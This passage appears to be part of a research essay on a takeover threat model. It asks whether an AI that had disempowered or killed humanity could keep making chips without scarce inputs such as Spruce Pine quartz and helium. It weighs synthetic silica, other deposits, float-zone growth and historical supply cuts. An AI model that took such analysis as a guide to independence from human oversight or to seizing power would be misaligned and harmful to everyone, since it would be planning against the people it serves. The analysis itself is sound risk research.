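The most radical way to escape a shortage of chip materials is to compute with something else. Solar panels would be fairly easy to make from other materials. Byrnes listed several kinds that don't use crystalline silicon, including ones based on dyes, polymers and perovskites, and expected at least one to be straightforward to make. But Byrnes thought chips were much more likely than solar panels to hold an AI back.

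Engineers can already make processors without a silicon crystal. In 2021, the chip designer Arm and the company PragmatIC built a small one on a sheet of plastic, using transistors made of a metal oxide. The finished circuit needed no crucible and no silicon wafer. It had about 56,000 transistors and other components and ran at 29 kilohertz, whereas an H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors and runs tens of thousands of times faster. Plastic processors could control a pump or a valve, which would spare silicon for other uses, but they are far too small and slow to run a large AI.

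Biology is more promising, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts and grows from food, water and air. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop small, "semi-biological" machines that copy themselves. She was mainly thinking of a replacement for robots, but machines that could copy themselves from common elements might also be able to build computers without quartz from Spruce Pine or helium from Qatar.

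Lee grants that enough clever AIs would probably find another approach, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Lee compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine with both a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch.

The record of biological computing so far supports Lee. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used DNA to find a route through a network of seven points, which took about a week of laboratory work. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at Caltech built a circuit of 130 DNA strands that took several hours to work out the square root of a four-bit number. More recently, researchers in Australia trained about 800,000 living brain cells in a dish to play a crude game of Pong. All of these systems fall many orders of magnitude short of what a single AI chip can do.

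An AI also couldn't move directly onto a computer that worked like a brain. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that chips multiply together with fair precision, and living neurons can't simply load those numbers and run them. The AI would have to train a new mind on the new hardware, and it would then face the same worry people have about AI, that the new mind might not share its goals. Molecular machines that did ordinary digital arithmetic would avoid this problem, but nobody has a working design for one that could compete with silicon.

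Cotra and Lee agree that they differ on how quickly systems far more intelligent than any person could discover radically new technology. Cotra finds it hard to argue that the chance of a quick breakthrough is very low. Lee's estimate of "decades" is an intuition about how long new paradigms take, and past paradigms all came from human researchers. Neither gives a step-by-step account that someone could check, so molecular computing is a weak basis for expecting an AI to escape its dependence on scarce materials within a few years.

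However, an AI might not need to escape that quickly. At a loss rate of 9% a year, about 350,000 of its 15 million H100-equivalents would still work after 40 years, which is far more computing power than any laboratory had when Adleman did his test-tube experiments. A delay of decades would stop such an AI from growing and leave it exposed to any rival that could still make chips, but the AI might still have time to invent a replacement.

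## Quartz: other deposits, purification and synthetic silica

An AI that used electron beams and older chip designs would still need crucibles, and the quartz for those comes mostly from Spruce Pine. This quartz is the usual example for the argument's fourth premise, that there is a material nobody could replace for years. The premise holds for quartz only if four alternatives all fail: other natural deposits, harsher purification of ordinary quartz, silica made from purified chemicals, and crystal growth without a crucible.

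### Why the quartz is so clean

According to The Quartz Corp's *Geology*, Spruce Pine's rock began as ocean sediments, which the collision of two continents pushed deep under North America about 350 million years ago. The nearly waterless melt described earlier then became pegmatite, a coarse-grained rock whose quartz has very few inclusions. The Quartz Corp and Sibelco are the district's two producers.

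Only some of the district's rock yields ultra-pure quartz. In *Characterization of a Ultra High Purity Quartz Deposit*, Susina, Swanson and Christiansen compared rock from a mine that produces it with similar rock nearby. The main minerals and the oxygen isotopes looked much the same, so prospectors could not use either to find suitable rock. Producers test new rock by running as much as 100 tons of it through their processing lines.

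Quartz contains impurities in three places. Some are in grains of other minerals, such as feldspar and mica, which a refiner can separate after crushing the rock. Some are in fluid inclusions, tiny pockets of water and gas that the crystal trapped as it grew or cracked. The rest are in the crystal lattice, the regular framework of silicon and oxygen atoms, where acid can't reach them while the lattice is intact. A titanium atom can take the place of a silicon atom in the lattice. An aluminium atom can too, but it has one less positive charge, so a small ion such as lithium or sodium usually sits nearby to balance the charge.

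The effect of these impurities depends on how much of the crucible gets into the silicon. The melt slowly dissolves the crucible wall, perhaps taking up as much as a kilogram while a 270-kilogram ingot grows. If the quartz contains 16 parts per million of aluminium, that kilogram adds about 60 parts per billion of aluminium to the melt. The growing crystal takes up aluminium at only about 1/500 of its concentration in the liquid, which leaves roughly 0.1 parts per billion in the ingot. For iron and titanium, the fraction is below 1/100,000. Boron enters the crystal much more easily, but clean quartz contains very little of it, and growers often add far more on purpose.

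Lithium, sodium and potassium also damage the crucible. They soften the glass so that it sags, and they make patches of it crystallise and flake off. A flake that drifts into the growing ingot can ruin its single-crystal structure. Fluid inclusions leave bubbles in the glass, which can release particles when the melt dissolves the glass around them. Slightly dirtier quartz would therefore often cause more ingots to fail, which an AI could tolerate better than a company could.

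### How much of the supply comes from one district

The published shares differ because they cover different products and producers. The American Ceramic Society puts Spruce Pine's share of the quartz for crucibles at 70 to 90%. Chen, Thomas and Johnson, of the consultancy CRU, count all high-purity quartz shipped in 2023, including quartz for optical fibre and special glass. They attribute about 85% of it to three producers in two countries: Sibelco, The Quartz Corp and China's Pacific Quartz. Because that figure includes a Chinese producer, Spruce Pine's share of this wider market must be below 85%. Semiconductor Digest attributes about 95% of "ultra-high purity" quartz to the two Spruce Pine companies. In the newest edition of the Geological Survey's summary, Goodin ranks the United States first but gives no world total, so there is no public production figure to check these shares against.

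A large crucible weighs about 50 kilograms. At one crucible per 270 kilograms of silicon, the chip industry would need about 6,000 tonnes of quartz a year to process its 33,500 tonnes of polysilicon. Solar manufacturers used 65,000 tonnes of quartz in 2023, according to Chen and colleagues. If 10 to 30% of all crucible quartz comes from outside Spruce Pine, those other sources supply 7,000 to 21,000 tonnes a year. That is more than the whole chip industry needs, though much of it is probably below the grade chip suppliers accept.

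AI chips need far less quartz. The 3,000 to 8,000 crucibles a year estimated earlier for processors, memory and packaging would take 150 to 400 tonnes.

### Hurricane Helene

Both Spruce Pine producers stopped work on September 26, 2024, as Hurricane Helene approached. The storm flooded the area, cut off its power and damaged about 40 miles of railway, which Semiconductor Digest warned might take months to repair. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024) dates Sibelco's restart of production and shipments to October 10, two weeks after the shutdown. The Quartz Corp restarted gradually while up to a quarter of its staff helped the community. Damage to both companies' operations was minor, and Goodin reported that both were able to return to full capacity in October.

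Existing stocks covered the gap in supply. The Quartz Corp (2024) purifies its quartz in Norway and already had plenty of raw material there, as well as safety stocks of finished sand. GlobalWafers told the Taipei Times (2024) that its crucible suppliers had enough inventory to meet its needs. Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies* reports that the big wafer makers have stockpiles of three to eight months, but that range may describe their inventories in general, not their quartz.

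Wafer shipments barely changed at first. They were 3,214 million square inches in the third quarter of 2024 (SEMI, 2024) and 3,182 million in the fourth, a fall of 1%. They fell another 9% in the first quarter of 2025 but were still 2.2% higher than a year earlier. SEMI (2025) attributed the first-quarter fall mainly to seasonality and accumulated inventories, and a quartz shortage would have been unlikely to leave customers with too many wafers. By the second quarter, shipments had reached 3,327 million square inches, 9.6% more than a year before (SEMI, 2025).

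The mine closure was a mild test, because it lasted weeks and the stocks would have lasted months. It doesn't refute the American Ceramic Society's claim that advanced chip production would halt "within months" if Spruce Pine stopped shipping. But that claim assumes nobody would bring other quartz into use in the meantime.

### Other natural deposits

China has the strongest reason to look for other quartz. Bela (2026), in *Tibet quartz discovery boosts China’s self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials*, reported that it has imported most of its high-purity supply from the United States. Chinese geologists were already searching by 2010, when Zhang and Chen, in *Characteristics of Granitic Pegmatite with High-Purity Quartz in Spruce Pine Region, USA*, identified the Altay region of Xinjiang as promising because some of its pegmatites resembled Spruce Pine's. In April 2025 China's Ministry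 of Natural Resources announced more than 35 million tons of reserves in Xinjiang and Henan. Goodin reports that initial tests reached 99.995 to 99.998% purity, compared with more than 99.999% for quartz from Spruce Pine.

That comparison often overstates the gap. The usual industry benchmark, IOTA standard sand from Sibelco's Spruce Pine operation, has just under 20 parts per million of impurities. This makes it about 99.998% pure, the same as the best result in the Chinese tests. Only the purer Spruce Pine grades reach 99.999%.

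Two recent laboratory studies allow a closer comparison. *Mineralogy and Preparation of High-Purity Quartz* (2025) tested pegmatite from the Qinling mountains in central China. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Tibet leucogranite as a potential high-purity-quartz raw material*, tested a pale granite from Tibet and compared it with the benchmark. The table shows the cleaner sample from each study, in parts per million:

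| Impurity | Spruce Pine benchmark | Qinling | Tibet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 16.2 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Titanium | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Lithium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Sodium | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Potassium | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Boron | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Total | under 20 | 28 | 30 |

The Qinling sample has less than half as much lithium, sodium and potassium as the benchmark, and these elements soften a crucible. Its excess impurities are almost all aluminium and titanium, most of which stays in the melt as the ingot grows. On these figures, the quartz might make a usable crucible. The Tibetan quartz looks worse, mainly because of its lithium, and Sun and colleagues say refiners would have to remove more lithium and titanium to approach the benchmark. But both teams purified only small batches, Sun and colleagues took their two samples from a single outcrop, and neither team made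 a crucible. Bubbles could still spoil the glass even if the chemical analysis looked good.

Companies are slow to open new mines. Chen and colleagues mention long development times and slow qualification, and they think rock comparable to Spruce Pine's is scarcer than processing plants. But an AI that wanted only AI chips could manage with a very small mine. About a third of the rock in both Chinese studies is quartz, so producing 400 tonnes of quartz a year would take a few thousand tonnes of rock, even with heavy losses. If a thousandth of China's announced reserves were good enough for crucibles, that would last nearly 90 years.

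Recent growth also suggests that supply can expand fairly quickly. Solar makers' use of high-purity quartz rose from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, an increase of about six times the chip industry's annual use. Average prices more than doubled, to over $20 a kilogram, then collapsed in 2024 as Chinese solar makers had too many factories. Much of the extra quartz must have come from existing mines, so this is better evidence about enlarging a source than about finding one. It seems plausible that a known deposit could produce its first few hundred tonnes in a year or two, with further time needed for trial ingots.

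### Purifying ordinary quartz

The Qinling study shows how refiners turn rock into crucible sand. The team milled the rock into grains of 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres. A shaking table then separated the grains by density, a magnet removed iron-bearing minerals, and flotation in a chemical bath removed feldspar and mica. The quartz was then 99.95% free of other minerals but still contained 662 parts per million of impurities.

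The team next heated it to 900 °C for two hours and dropped it into cold water. Many of the fluid inclusions burst, and the grains cracked, which opened paths for acid. Six hours in hydrofluoric, hydrochloric and nitric acid at 80 °C cut total impurities to 28 parts per million. Sodium fell from 152 to 0.7 and aluminium from 286 to 22, but titanium fell only from 3.5 to 3.3.

Sun and colleagues then roasted the acid-washed sand with chlorine compounds. This removed over 90% of the remaining sodium from their cleaner sample, but only a quarter of the lithium and about 15% of the titanium. Total impurities fell from 34 to 30 parts per million.

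More heat and more acid wouldn't help much, because atoms in the lattice have to work their way out through solid crystal. For a round grain of radius r, removing most of an impurity takes roughly:

t = 0.2 · r² / D

D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast the impurity spreads. For titanium in quartz at 1,000 °C it is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ square metres a second, so a grain 0.2 millimetres across would need about 160 years. Grinding the grains ten times finer would cut this to under two years, but powder that fine picks up impurities from the mill and traps gas when it melts. Lithium moves much faster, but it tends to stay beside the aluminium whose charge it balances.

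Refiners can therefore clean up quartz with many inclusions if its lattice is good, but they can't turn just any quartz into crucible sand. Semiconductor Digest expected that other quartz could replace Spruce Pine's only to a limited extent, and that it would cost much more to purify and still be less pure. However, the equipment is standard for mining and chemical processing, and a line for a few hundred tonnes a year would be small.

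### Synthetic silica

To get everything out of the lattice, a chemist has to take the lattice apart. Producers already do this to make polysilicon, and the same approach works for silica. They turn crude silicon into silicon tetrachloride, a liquid that boils at 58 °C. Titanium forms a similar chloride, but it boils at 136 °C, so distillation separates the two. Burning the purified liquid in a flame of hydrogen and oxygen then gives pure silica:

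SiCl₄ + 2 H₂ + O₂ → SiO₂ + 4 HCl

Synthetic silica usually contains well under one part per million of metals, which makes it much cleaner than anything from Spruce Pine. Producers can make it by reacting a distilled silicon compound with water to form a gel, then drying the gel and firing it into grains. Some makers of chip-grade crucibles already line them with synthetic silica.

An AI that could make polysilicon would also have enough raw material for synthetic silica crucibles. By the equation given earlier, the Siemens process produces three molecules of silicon tetrachloride for each atom of silicon deposited on the rod. Burning all of this by-product would yield 6.4 kilograms of silica per kilogram of silicon. A 50-kilogram crucible for a 270-kilogram ingot needs less than 0.2 kilograms of silica per kilogram of silicon, or about 3% of that yield. Polysilicon plants normally recycle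 the silicon tetrachloride, and diverting a few per cent of it would hardly affect them.

TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, wrote after the hurricane that synthetic quartz was not yet made at the scale needed to replace Spruce Pine's. This is true of crucible sand, but manufacturers already make more synthetic silica for optical fibre than chips would require. Fibre is mostly synthetic silica and weighs about 27 grams per kilometre without its coating. Fibre makers produce roughly 500 million kilometres a year, which takes over 13,000 tonnes of silica, twice the weight of all the chip industry's crucibles.

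Fibre plants, however, make solid glass rods rather than the sand used for crucibles. Someone would have to turn the glass into clean grains of the right size or learn to shape it directly. Silica made in a flame also contains traces of water, which make it softer when hot. Crucible makers therefore use synthetic silica only for the inner surface and cheaper natural quartz for the outside, where impurities matter less. A graphite holder supports the crucible during crystal growth. A human company might need two or three years to build a plant and qualify its product, or less if it could convert a fibre plant.

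Manufacturers also grow cultured quartz for electronic timing devices. They dissolve natural quartz in a hot alkaline solution at very high pressure and let it recrystallise on seed crystals. The feedstock is a lower grade of quartz called lascas, which comes mostly from Brazil and Madagascar, and Goodin estimates that reserves are large. Cultured quartz can replace high-purity quartz, but few buyers use it that way because of its price. In 2025 it cost about $200 a kilogram, compared with $12 for the most expensive natural high-purity quartz.

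For AI chips this difference is trivial. At $200 a kilogram, the quartz for a crucible costs $10,000 instead of $600. Spread over 500 to 1,000 wafers, that is $10 to $20 each, and a wafer of AI processors brings in around a million dollars. The price matters much more to solar manufacturers, but even they could survive a 40-fold increase. Rethink Research reported that the price of the best crucible quartz had risen that much by 2023, far more than the average price had, and that quartz then made up 1 to 3% of the cost of a solar panel.

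### Growing silicon without a crucible

Float-zone growth avoids the crucible altogether. The grower hangs a rod of polysilicon upright and passes it through a coil carrying a high-frequency current, which melts a short section. Surface tension holds the melt in place between the solid parts. As the molten zone moves along the rod from a seed crystal, the silicon behind it freezes into a single crystal, and most impurities stay in the liquid. After one pass, the concentration at distance x from the seed is:

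C = C₀ · [1 − (1 − k) · e^(−kx/L)]

C₀ is the starting concentration, L is the length of the molten zone, and k is the ratio of an impurity's concentration in the newly frozen solid to its concentration in the liquid. With a two-centimetre zone, one pass lowers the aluminium concentration at a point one metre along the rod by about 90%, and the iron concentration by over 99.9%. The grower can repeat the pass to purify the rod further.

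Manufacturers have used the process since the 1950s and still rely on it for power electronics and radiation detectors. The ingots are purer than those from crucibles and contain about a hundredth as much oxygen, but a little oxygen strengthens a wafer and helps trap stray metals. Growers also need smooth, crack-free rods of polysilicon, which cost more than chunks.

The main drawback is that commercial float-zone wafers are at most 200 millimetres across. Wider ones need more power in the coil, which can cause electric arcs, and the larger melt is hard to hold. A 200-millimetre wafer has room for about 23 chips the size of an H100, compared with about 60 on a 300-millimetre one. An AI would need over two and a half times as many wafers for the same number of chips, and the machines in advanced fabs handle only the larger size. It could mount small wafers in 300-millimetre carriers, as some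 laboratories do, or rebuild the handling equipment. Either would be awkward and slow for a company that wanted full output, but would let an AI with no crucibles keep making some chips.

### Geology, chemistry or price

The barrier to replacing Spruce Pine quartz is mostly price. Spruce Pine's geology makes its quartz the cheapest of its quality, and purification can't remove the impurities locked in the crystal lattice of poorer quartz. But chemists can make purer silica from ordinary silicon, which adds well under a dollar to the cost of each AI chip. Companies have had little reason to build a supply of crucibles made from it while Spruce Pine quartz remains available.

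An AI that lost Spruce Pine would still need time to build plants and run trial ingots. Suppose that took three years. If its fabs were already running without people and it had one year's stock of crucibles, production would stop for two years. If the rest of its industry took two years to get ready, the same stock would cover the third year and production wouldn't stop. The fourth premise is therefore true of quartz only in a weak sense, because a new source could take a few years but probably not the many years the argument requires.

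The same reasoning applies to other inputs, such as photoresists and cleaning chemicals, that are scarce because they are hard to make or purify, not because their elements are rare. Their recipes may, however, be much harder to work out than silica's.

It doesn't carry over well to helium, because the atoms are scarce. Air contains only about 5 parts per million of helium. At the average of 350 litres a wafer, making 3.5 million AI wafers a year would require all the helium in more than 230 billion cubic metres of air, which is roughly what 50 very large air-separation plants take in in a year. Better purification methods could not reduce the amount of air needed.

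## How fast people have replaced materials that were cut off

Nobody has tested the three-year estimate for a new supply of crucible quartz, because Spruce Pine reopened after Hurricane Helene before stocks ran out. But people have lost other materials for longer, and the time they took to replace them is the best available baseline for the fourth premise, that an AI could not open another source for years. In each case, the first usable output came well before the replacement met all demand, if it ever did. The first output would matter most to an AI that needs only a few hundred tonnes of quartz a year.

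### Neon from Ukraine

Fighting in Ukraine has disrupted the neon supply twice, first when the conflict with Russia began in 2014. At the time, a few Ukrainian firms purified most of the neon that chipmakers' lasers need. The price rose by 600%, according to *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission. Industry analysts expected new plants to take years. Chipmakers paid the higher price and recycled as much neon as they could, and the price later settled.

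Neon buyers only partly moved away from Ukraine after 2014. DeCarlo and Goodman found that Ukraine lost about 20% of the world market after that year as Chinese producers and at least one American firm expanded. Crude neon is scarce, so purifying it is profitable in only a limited number of places. In 2022, nearly all the semiconductor-grade neon in the United States still came from Ukraine.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test. TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022) reported that Ingas and Cryoin, two Ukrainian companies that made 45 to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, had stopped work. Ukrainian plants had also been purifying crude neon from Russia. According to JRC, the European Commission's research centre, Russian producers reportedly began releasing this neon into the air because they had nowhere to store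 it. Russia then restricted its exports of purified gases in mid-2022, according to SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time*.

Cryoin expected neon stocks to last at least three months, according to Tech.co. Richard Barnett of Supplyframe, which tracks electronics supplies, estimated that new producers would need nine months to two years to reach full output. If both were right and nothing else had changed, chipmakers would have run short for between six and 21 months. Yet no major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon, and worldwide chip sales set a record that year. Recycling, Chinese neon and a slump in demand for memory chips later in the year all helped.

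South Korea had also begun work on a replacement before the invasion. The steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC started developing a domestic supply of neon in 2019 and produced the first of it in January 2022. By October, eight months after the invasion and about three years after the work began, Korean neon met 40% of SK Hynix's needs.

### Hydrogen fluoride and photoresist in South Korea

In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three chip and display materials to South Korea, including hydrogen fluoride and photoresist. A licence could take up to three months, but Korean firms usually held only one to two months of stock because the chemicals are toxic and hard to store, according to AnandTech's *LG Display & SK Hynix Looking to Diversify Industrial Suppliers*.

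*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) estimates that Japan's restrictions cut its hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea by 87.9% in value and 97.5% in quantity, based on a comparison with Japan's exports of other products and to other countries. Japan had supplied 32% of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports by value in 2018. That share probably understates how much Korea's chipmakers relied on Japan, since Goodman and colleagues cite press reports that Japan made 70% of the world's hydrogen fluoride for etching.

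Korean buyers turned to several other sources of hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports from Taiwan rose by 144% and imports from the United States by 282%. Japan's exports to the United States also nearly doubled, so some Japanese hydrogen fluoride may have reached Korea through the United States.

Korean firms also built their own supply. By January 2, 2020, six months after the restrictions began, the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce liquid hydrogen fluoride with one part per trillion of impurities (Moon, *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*). The government helped by cutting the permit time for chemical plants from 75 days to 30. Soulbrain finished its new plant early, which suggests that it had planned the plant before the dispute. A company starting from nothing would probably have taken longer.

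Korea had imported all of its ultra-pure hydrogen fluoride gas, which fabs use for cleaning. SK Materials had a prototype by the end of 2019 and began mass production in June 2020, according to Park's *SK Group Starts Mass Production of Hydrogen Fluoride Gas*. In September 2020, 14 months after the restrictions began, Samsung announced that it had started using Korean hydrogen fluoride, but only in part of its process.

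Korea's total imports of chip-grade hydrofluoric acid fell from $159.5 million in 2018 to $72.9 million in 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. Some buyers then went back to Japan. *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* (Jeong, 2022) reported that imports from Japan grew 34% in 2021, though from a very low level.

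Photoresist took much longer to replace, even though Korea lost hardly any of it. The only resists Japan restricted were those for EUV lithography, and from December 2019 it allowed three-year bulk licences for some of them. Samsung also bought resist from a Belgian plant that the Japanese company JSR partly owned.

In 2019, Goodman and colleagues warned that production would stop once Korea's short-lived stocks of resist ran out. Because deliveries continued, this was never tested. Goodman and colleagues also expected firms that had given up EUV resist research to need several years to catch up, and Korea's experience suggests a similar timescale. ETNews (2022) reported that Samsung first used a Korean EUV resist in mass production in late 2022, for a single layer, after three years of intense effort. SemiMedia (2025) reported that Korea's reliance on Japanese photoresist fell from 93.2%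 in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024.

China has also had difficulty making its own photoresist. TrendForce cites press reports that China made only about 10% of the photoresist it used in 2024, and that a temporary halt in deliveries from the Japanese supplier Shin-Etsu in 2021 cut efficiency by about 20% at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

### Rubber in the United States

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97% of the US supply of natural rubber, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). American stocks peaked that April at 634,152 long tons (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms), enough for a little under ten months at the 1941 rate of use. To save tyres, the government rationed gasoline and imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. Rubber consumption in 1942 was about half that of 1941.

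Chemists already knew how to make a substitute called GR-S from three parts butadiene and one part styrene. Manufacturers already sold styrene, but nobody made butadiene commercially. The new programme produced its first synthetic rubber in May 1942, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*. PSLC, an educational website about polymers, gives GR-S output as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944. The 1943 output was roughly a quarter of the rubber the country had used in 1941, and the 1944 output was well over four fifths.

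Field argues that the US synthetic rubber programme was late and badly designed, though many histories call it a miracle. Planners had settled the basic design by November 1940. Three months later, Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled it to avoid paying for expensive plants. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, nobody had begun building a butadiene plant.

The planners also preferred to make butadiene from petroleum, which suited Standard Oil but required an untested process. Plants that used alcohol were cheaper and simpler to build. The three large alcohol plants all opened in 1943 and produced more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants opened in 1944 and produced less than theirs. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied about three quarters of the butadiene. The Rubber Survey Committee, which Roosevelt appointed in 1942,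 had recommended no further substitutions in the plans, to guard against delay.

Synthetic rubber wasn't good enough to end the shortage. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product, which took up to a third more labour, and aircraft tyres had to be made entirely from natural rubber. By the end of 1944, only 93,650 long tons of natural rubber remained, while synthetic rubber that nobody could use was piling up. This is one of the best historical examples for the argument from scarce materials, because the country still depended on natural rubber even with a huge supply of synthetic.

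Field estimates that building and running the 51 synthetic rubber plants cost slightly more than $2 billion, about as much as the atomic bomb project. Buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million.

### Uranium, graphite and heavy water

The wartime nuclear programmes are the closest match to chip materials because their main difficulty was purity. A reactor keeps running only if enough of the neutrons from each split uranium atom split other atoms, and a few parts per million of the wrong impurity can absorb too many of those neutrons.

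The Americans had plenty of uranium. In 1940 a Belgian mining executive, Edgar Sengier, had shipped more than a thousand tons of rich ore from the Congo to New York. But nobody had purified uranium to this standard in bulk. In April 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton asked Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St. Louis, to try a laboratory method on a large scale: dissolving a uranium compound in ether, which leaves most of the impurities behind in water. By July, Mallinckrodt was making about a ton of pure oxide a day. Chemists at Iowa State College worked out how to make uranium metal in quantity and had supplied about two tons by November.

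The reactor also needed graphite to slow the neutrons down. Carbon absorbs very few of them, but boron absorbs about 200,000 times as many per atom. Physicists measure absorption in barns. If x is the number of boron atoms per carbon atom, the average absorption per carbon atom is approximately:

σ = 0.0035 + 760x barns

One boron atom per million carbon atoms raises graphite's neutron absorption by about 22%. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard tested an ordinary commercial graphite and measured an absorption cross-section of 0.00668 barns. Szilard suspected impurities, and chemists at the National Carbon Company identified boron and spent about two years learning to remove it. Their purified graphite measured 0.00497 barns, and about two boron atoms per million carbon atoms would account for the difference. By November 1942 the company had shipped about 230 tonnes to Chicago, where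 the first reactor started up on December 2.

In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the neutron absorption of graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it was too high. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon pointed out that boron impurities could explain the result. Popular accounts blame the German failure on Bothe's mistake, but the historian Mark Walker argues that army officials knew purer graphite might work and considered it too expensive. They expected a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway to supply enough heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and also slows neutrons.

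The German nuclear programme depended on a single source of heavy water, the Vemork plant in Norway. Norwegian saboteurs destroyed the plant's heavy-water cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water in February 1943. The plant was producing again within months, but American bombers attacked it in November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying most of the remaining heavy water to Germany. No German plant replaced Vemork before the war ended. The last German reactor experiment, in early 1945, used about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water and failed to start a chain reaction.

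The Americans built heavy-water plants as insurance and started a heavy-water reactor in May 1944. Heavy water was therefore replaceable, but the German programme had far less money and urgency.

### What made replacement fast or slow

The table gathers the cases. Times run from the cut, or from the start of serious work where nothing was cut off.

| Case | Date of cut | Share lost | Stock held | First replacement output | Full replacement | Cost penalty |
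|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 2014 | Unclear | Unclear | Recycling, then new plants | Partial by 2022 | Price up 600% for a time |
| Neon | February 2022 | 45–54% of chip-grade supply | At least 3 months | Korean neon a month before the cut | 40% of SK Hynix's needs after 8 months | Temporary price rise |
| Hydrogen fluoride, Korea | July 2019 | About 88% of imports from Japan, by value | 1–2 months | Liquid in 6 months, gas in 11 | Partial | No clear figure |
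| EUV photoresist, Korea | July 2019 | Very little | Up to 3 months | Over 3 years, for one layer | Not reached by late 2022 | No clear figure |
| Rubber, United States | Early 1942 | 97% | Nearly 10 months | About 3 months | Large output in 2 years, but never complete | Over $2 billion, and up to a third more labour |
| Uranium purification, United States | None | None | Over 1,000 tons of ore | 3 months | Enough for a reactor in 8 months | No clear figure |
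| Graphite purification, United States | None | None | Ordinary graphite on sale | About 2 years | Enough for a reactor by late 1942 | No clear figure |
| Heavy water, Germany | February 1943 | Nearly all | Small | Repaired plant, within months | Never | No clear figure |

Hydrogen fluoride and photoresist make the most useful comparison, because Korea faced restrictions on both in the same month and had the same reasons to replace them. Korean firms took six months to produce hydrogen fluoride, a simple compound that they had to purify. They took over three years to get a replacement photoresist, a complex recipe that the supplier and the chipmaker have to adjust together, into use on a single chip layer. How fast a material can be replaced seems to depend more on knowing how to make it than on how pure it has to be.

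Existing plants and supplies also saved time. Soulbrain expanded a business it already had, and the alcohol plants could use farm surpluses left over from the Depression. The petroleum plants used a cheaper raw material, but they needed more equipment and started production later.

Reluctance to spend money explains several of the delays. Jones didn't want to pay for rubber factories before the war, and the German army didn't want to pay for better graphite. Cost should be less of an obstacle for chip materials, because they add little to the price of a chip. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that refining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves, which suggests that governments could ease many chokepoints by building refineries.

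Finding the cause of the problem mattered most for graphite, because until chemists identified boron, a buyer could easily have concluded that carbon itself was at fault. An AI replacing quartz would start with a published list of harmful elements, a known way to make synthetic silica, and fibre plants that already make it in bulk. That makes quartz much more like hydrogen fluoride than photoresist, so one to three years seems a reasonable estimate for replacing it. The cases are less useful for judging helium, because none of them involved replacing an element that was scarce everywhere. The 2014 neon shortage comes closest, and chipmakers got through it mainly by paying more and recycling.

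### Olson's argument about indispensable inputs

The economist Mancur Olson thought people generally overestimate how indispensable inputs are. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he studied British food supplies in three major wars. Britain depended heavily on imported food, yet blockades never starved it into surrender. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow crops, and people ate more of the grain that would otherwise have fed animals. Olson argued that the label "essential" is a poor guide to how much harm losing a good would do. A country that loses half its supply of a good can give up the least important uses first and then find substitutes for some of the others.

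Olson applied the same reasoning to the bombing of Germany. Allied planners targeted ball bearings because nearly every war machine needed them and about half of Germany's came from Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked the town in August and October 1943 and lost dozens of aircraft each time. The US government's own survey after the war found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production. German manufacturers had used up stocks, bought bearings from Sweden, moved machinery elsewhere, and redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings. The helium market responded similarly in 2026.

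Germany's fuel supply is the best evidence against Olson. In May 1944 the Allies began bombing the plants that made fuel from coal. According to the same survey, the plants' aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The air force had to ground aircraft and cut pilot training. Germany couldn't easily find a substitute because the synthetic fuel was already its substitute for imported oil, and the Allies kept bombing the plants again after workers repaired them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that the attacks on ball bearings would also have crippled production if the Allies had kept them up.

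The fuel campaign suggests that a shortage does most damage when an enemy keeps attacking each replacement. People who survived a takeover and still had weapons could repeatedly attack an AI's quartz mine or silica plant. If everyone were dead, the AI would face only one interruption in supply, which it could work around at its own pace. Olson's argument is therefore strongest when there are no survivors, the case in which Heninger thought an AI would be most likely to destroy itself.

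An AI could also give up unimportant uses. By making only AI chips, it could stretch its stocks much further than wartime America could stretch its rubber. But this wouldn't help if it couldn't get even the smaller amount it still needed.

### How far the comparison holds

Successful replacements are easier to remember and to find than failed ones, because companies and governments publicize new plants, while abandoned projects leave few records. Japan's wartime programme to make fuel from coal failed even though the country desperately needed fuel and had access to German methods. Japan planned to produce about 14 million barrels in 1943 but made about one million, by Daniel Yergin's account in *The Prize*, partly because it was short of steel and equipment.

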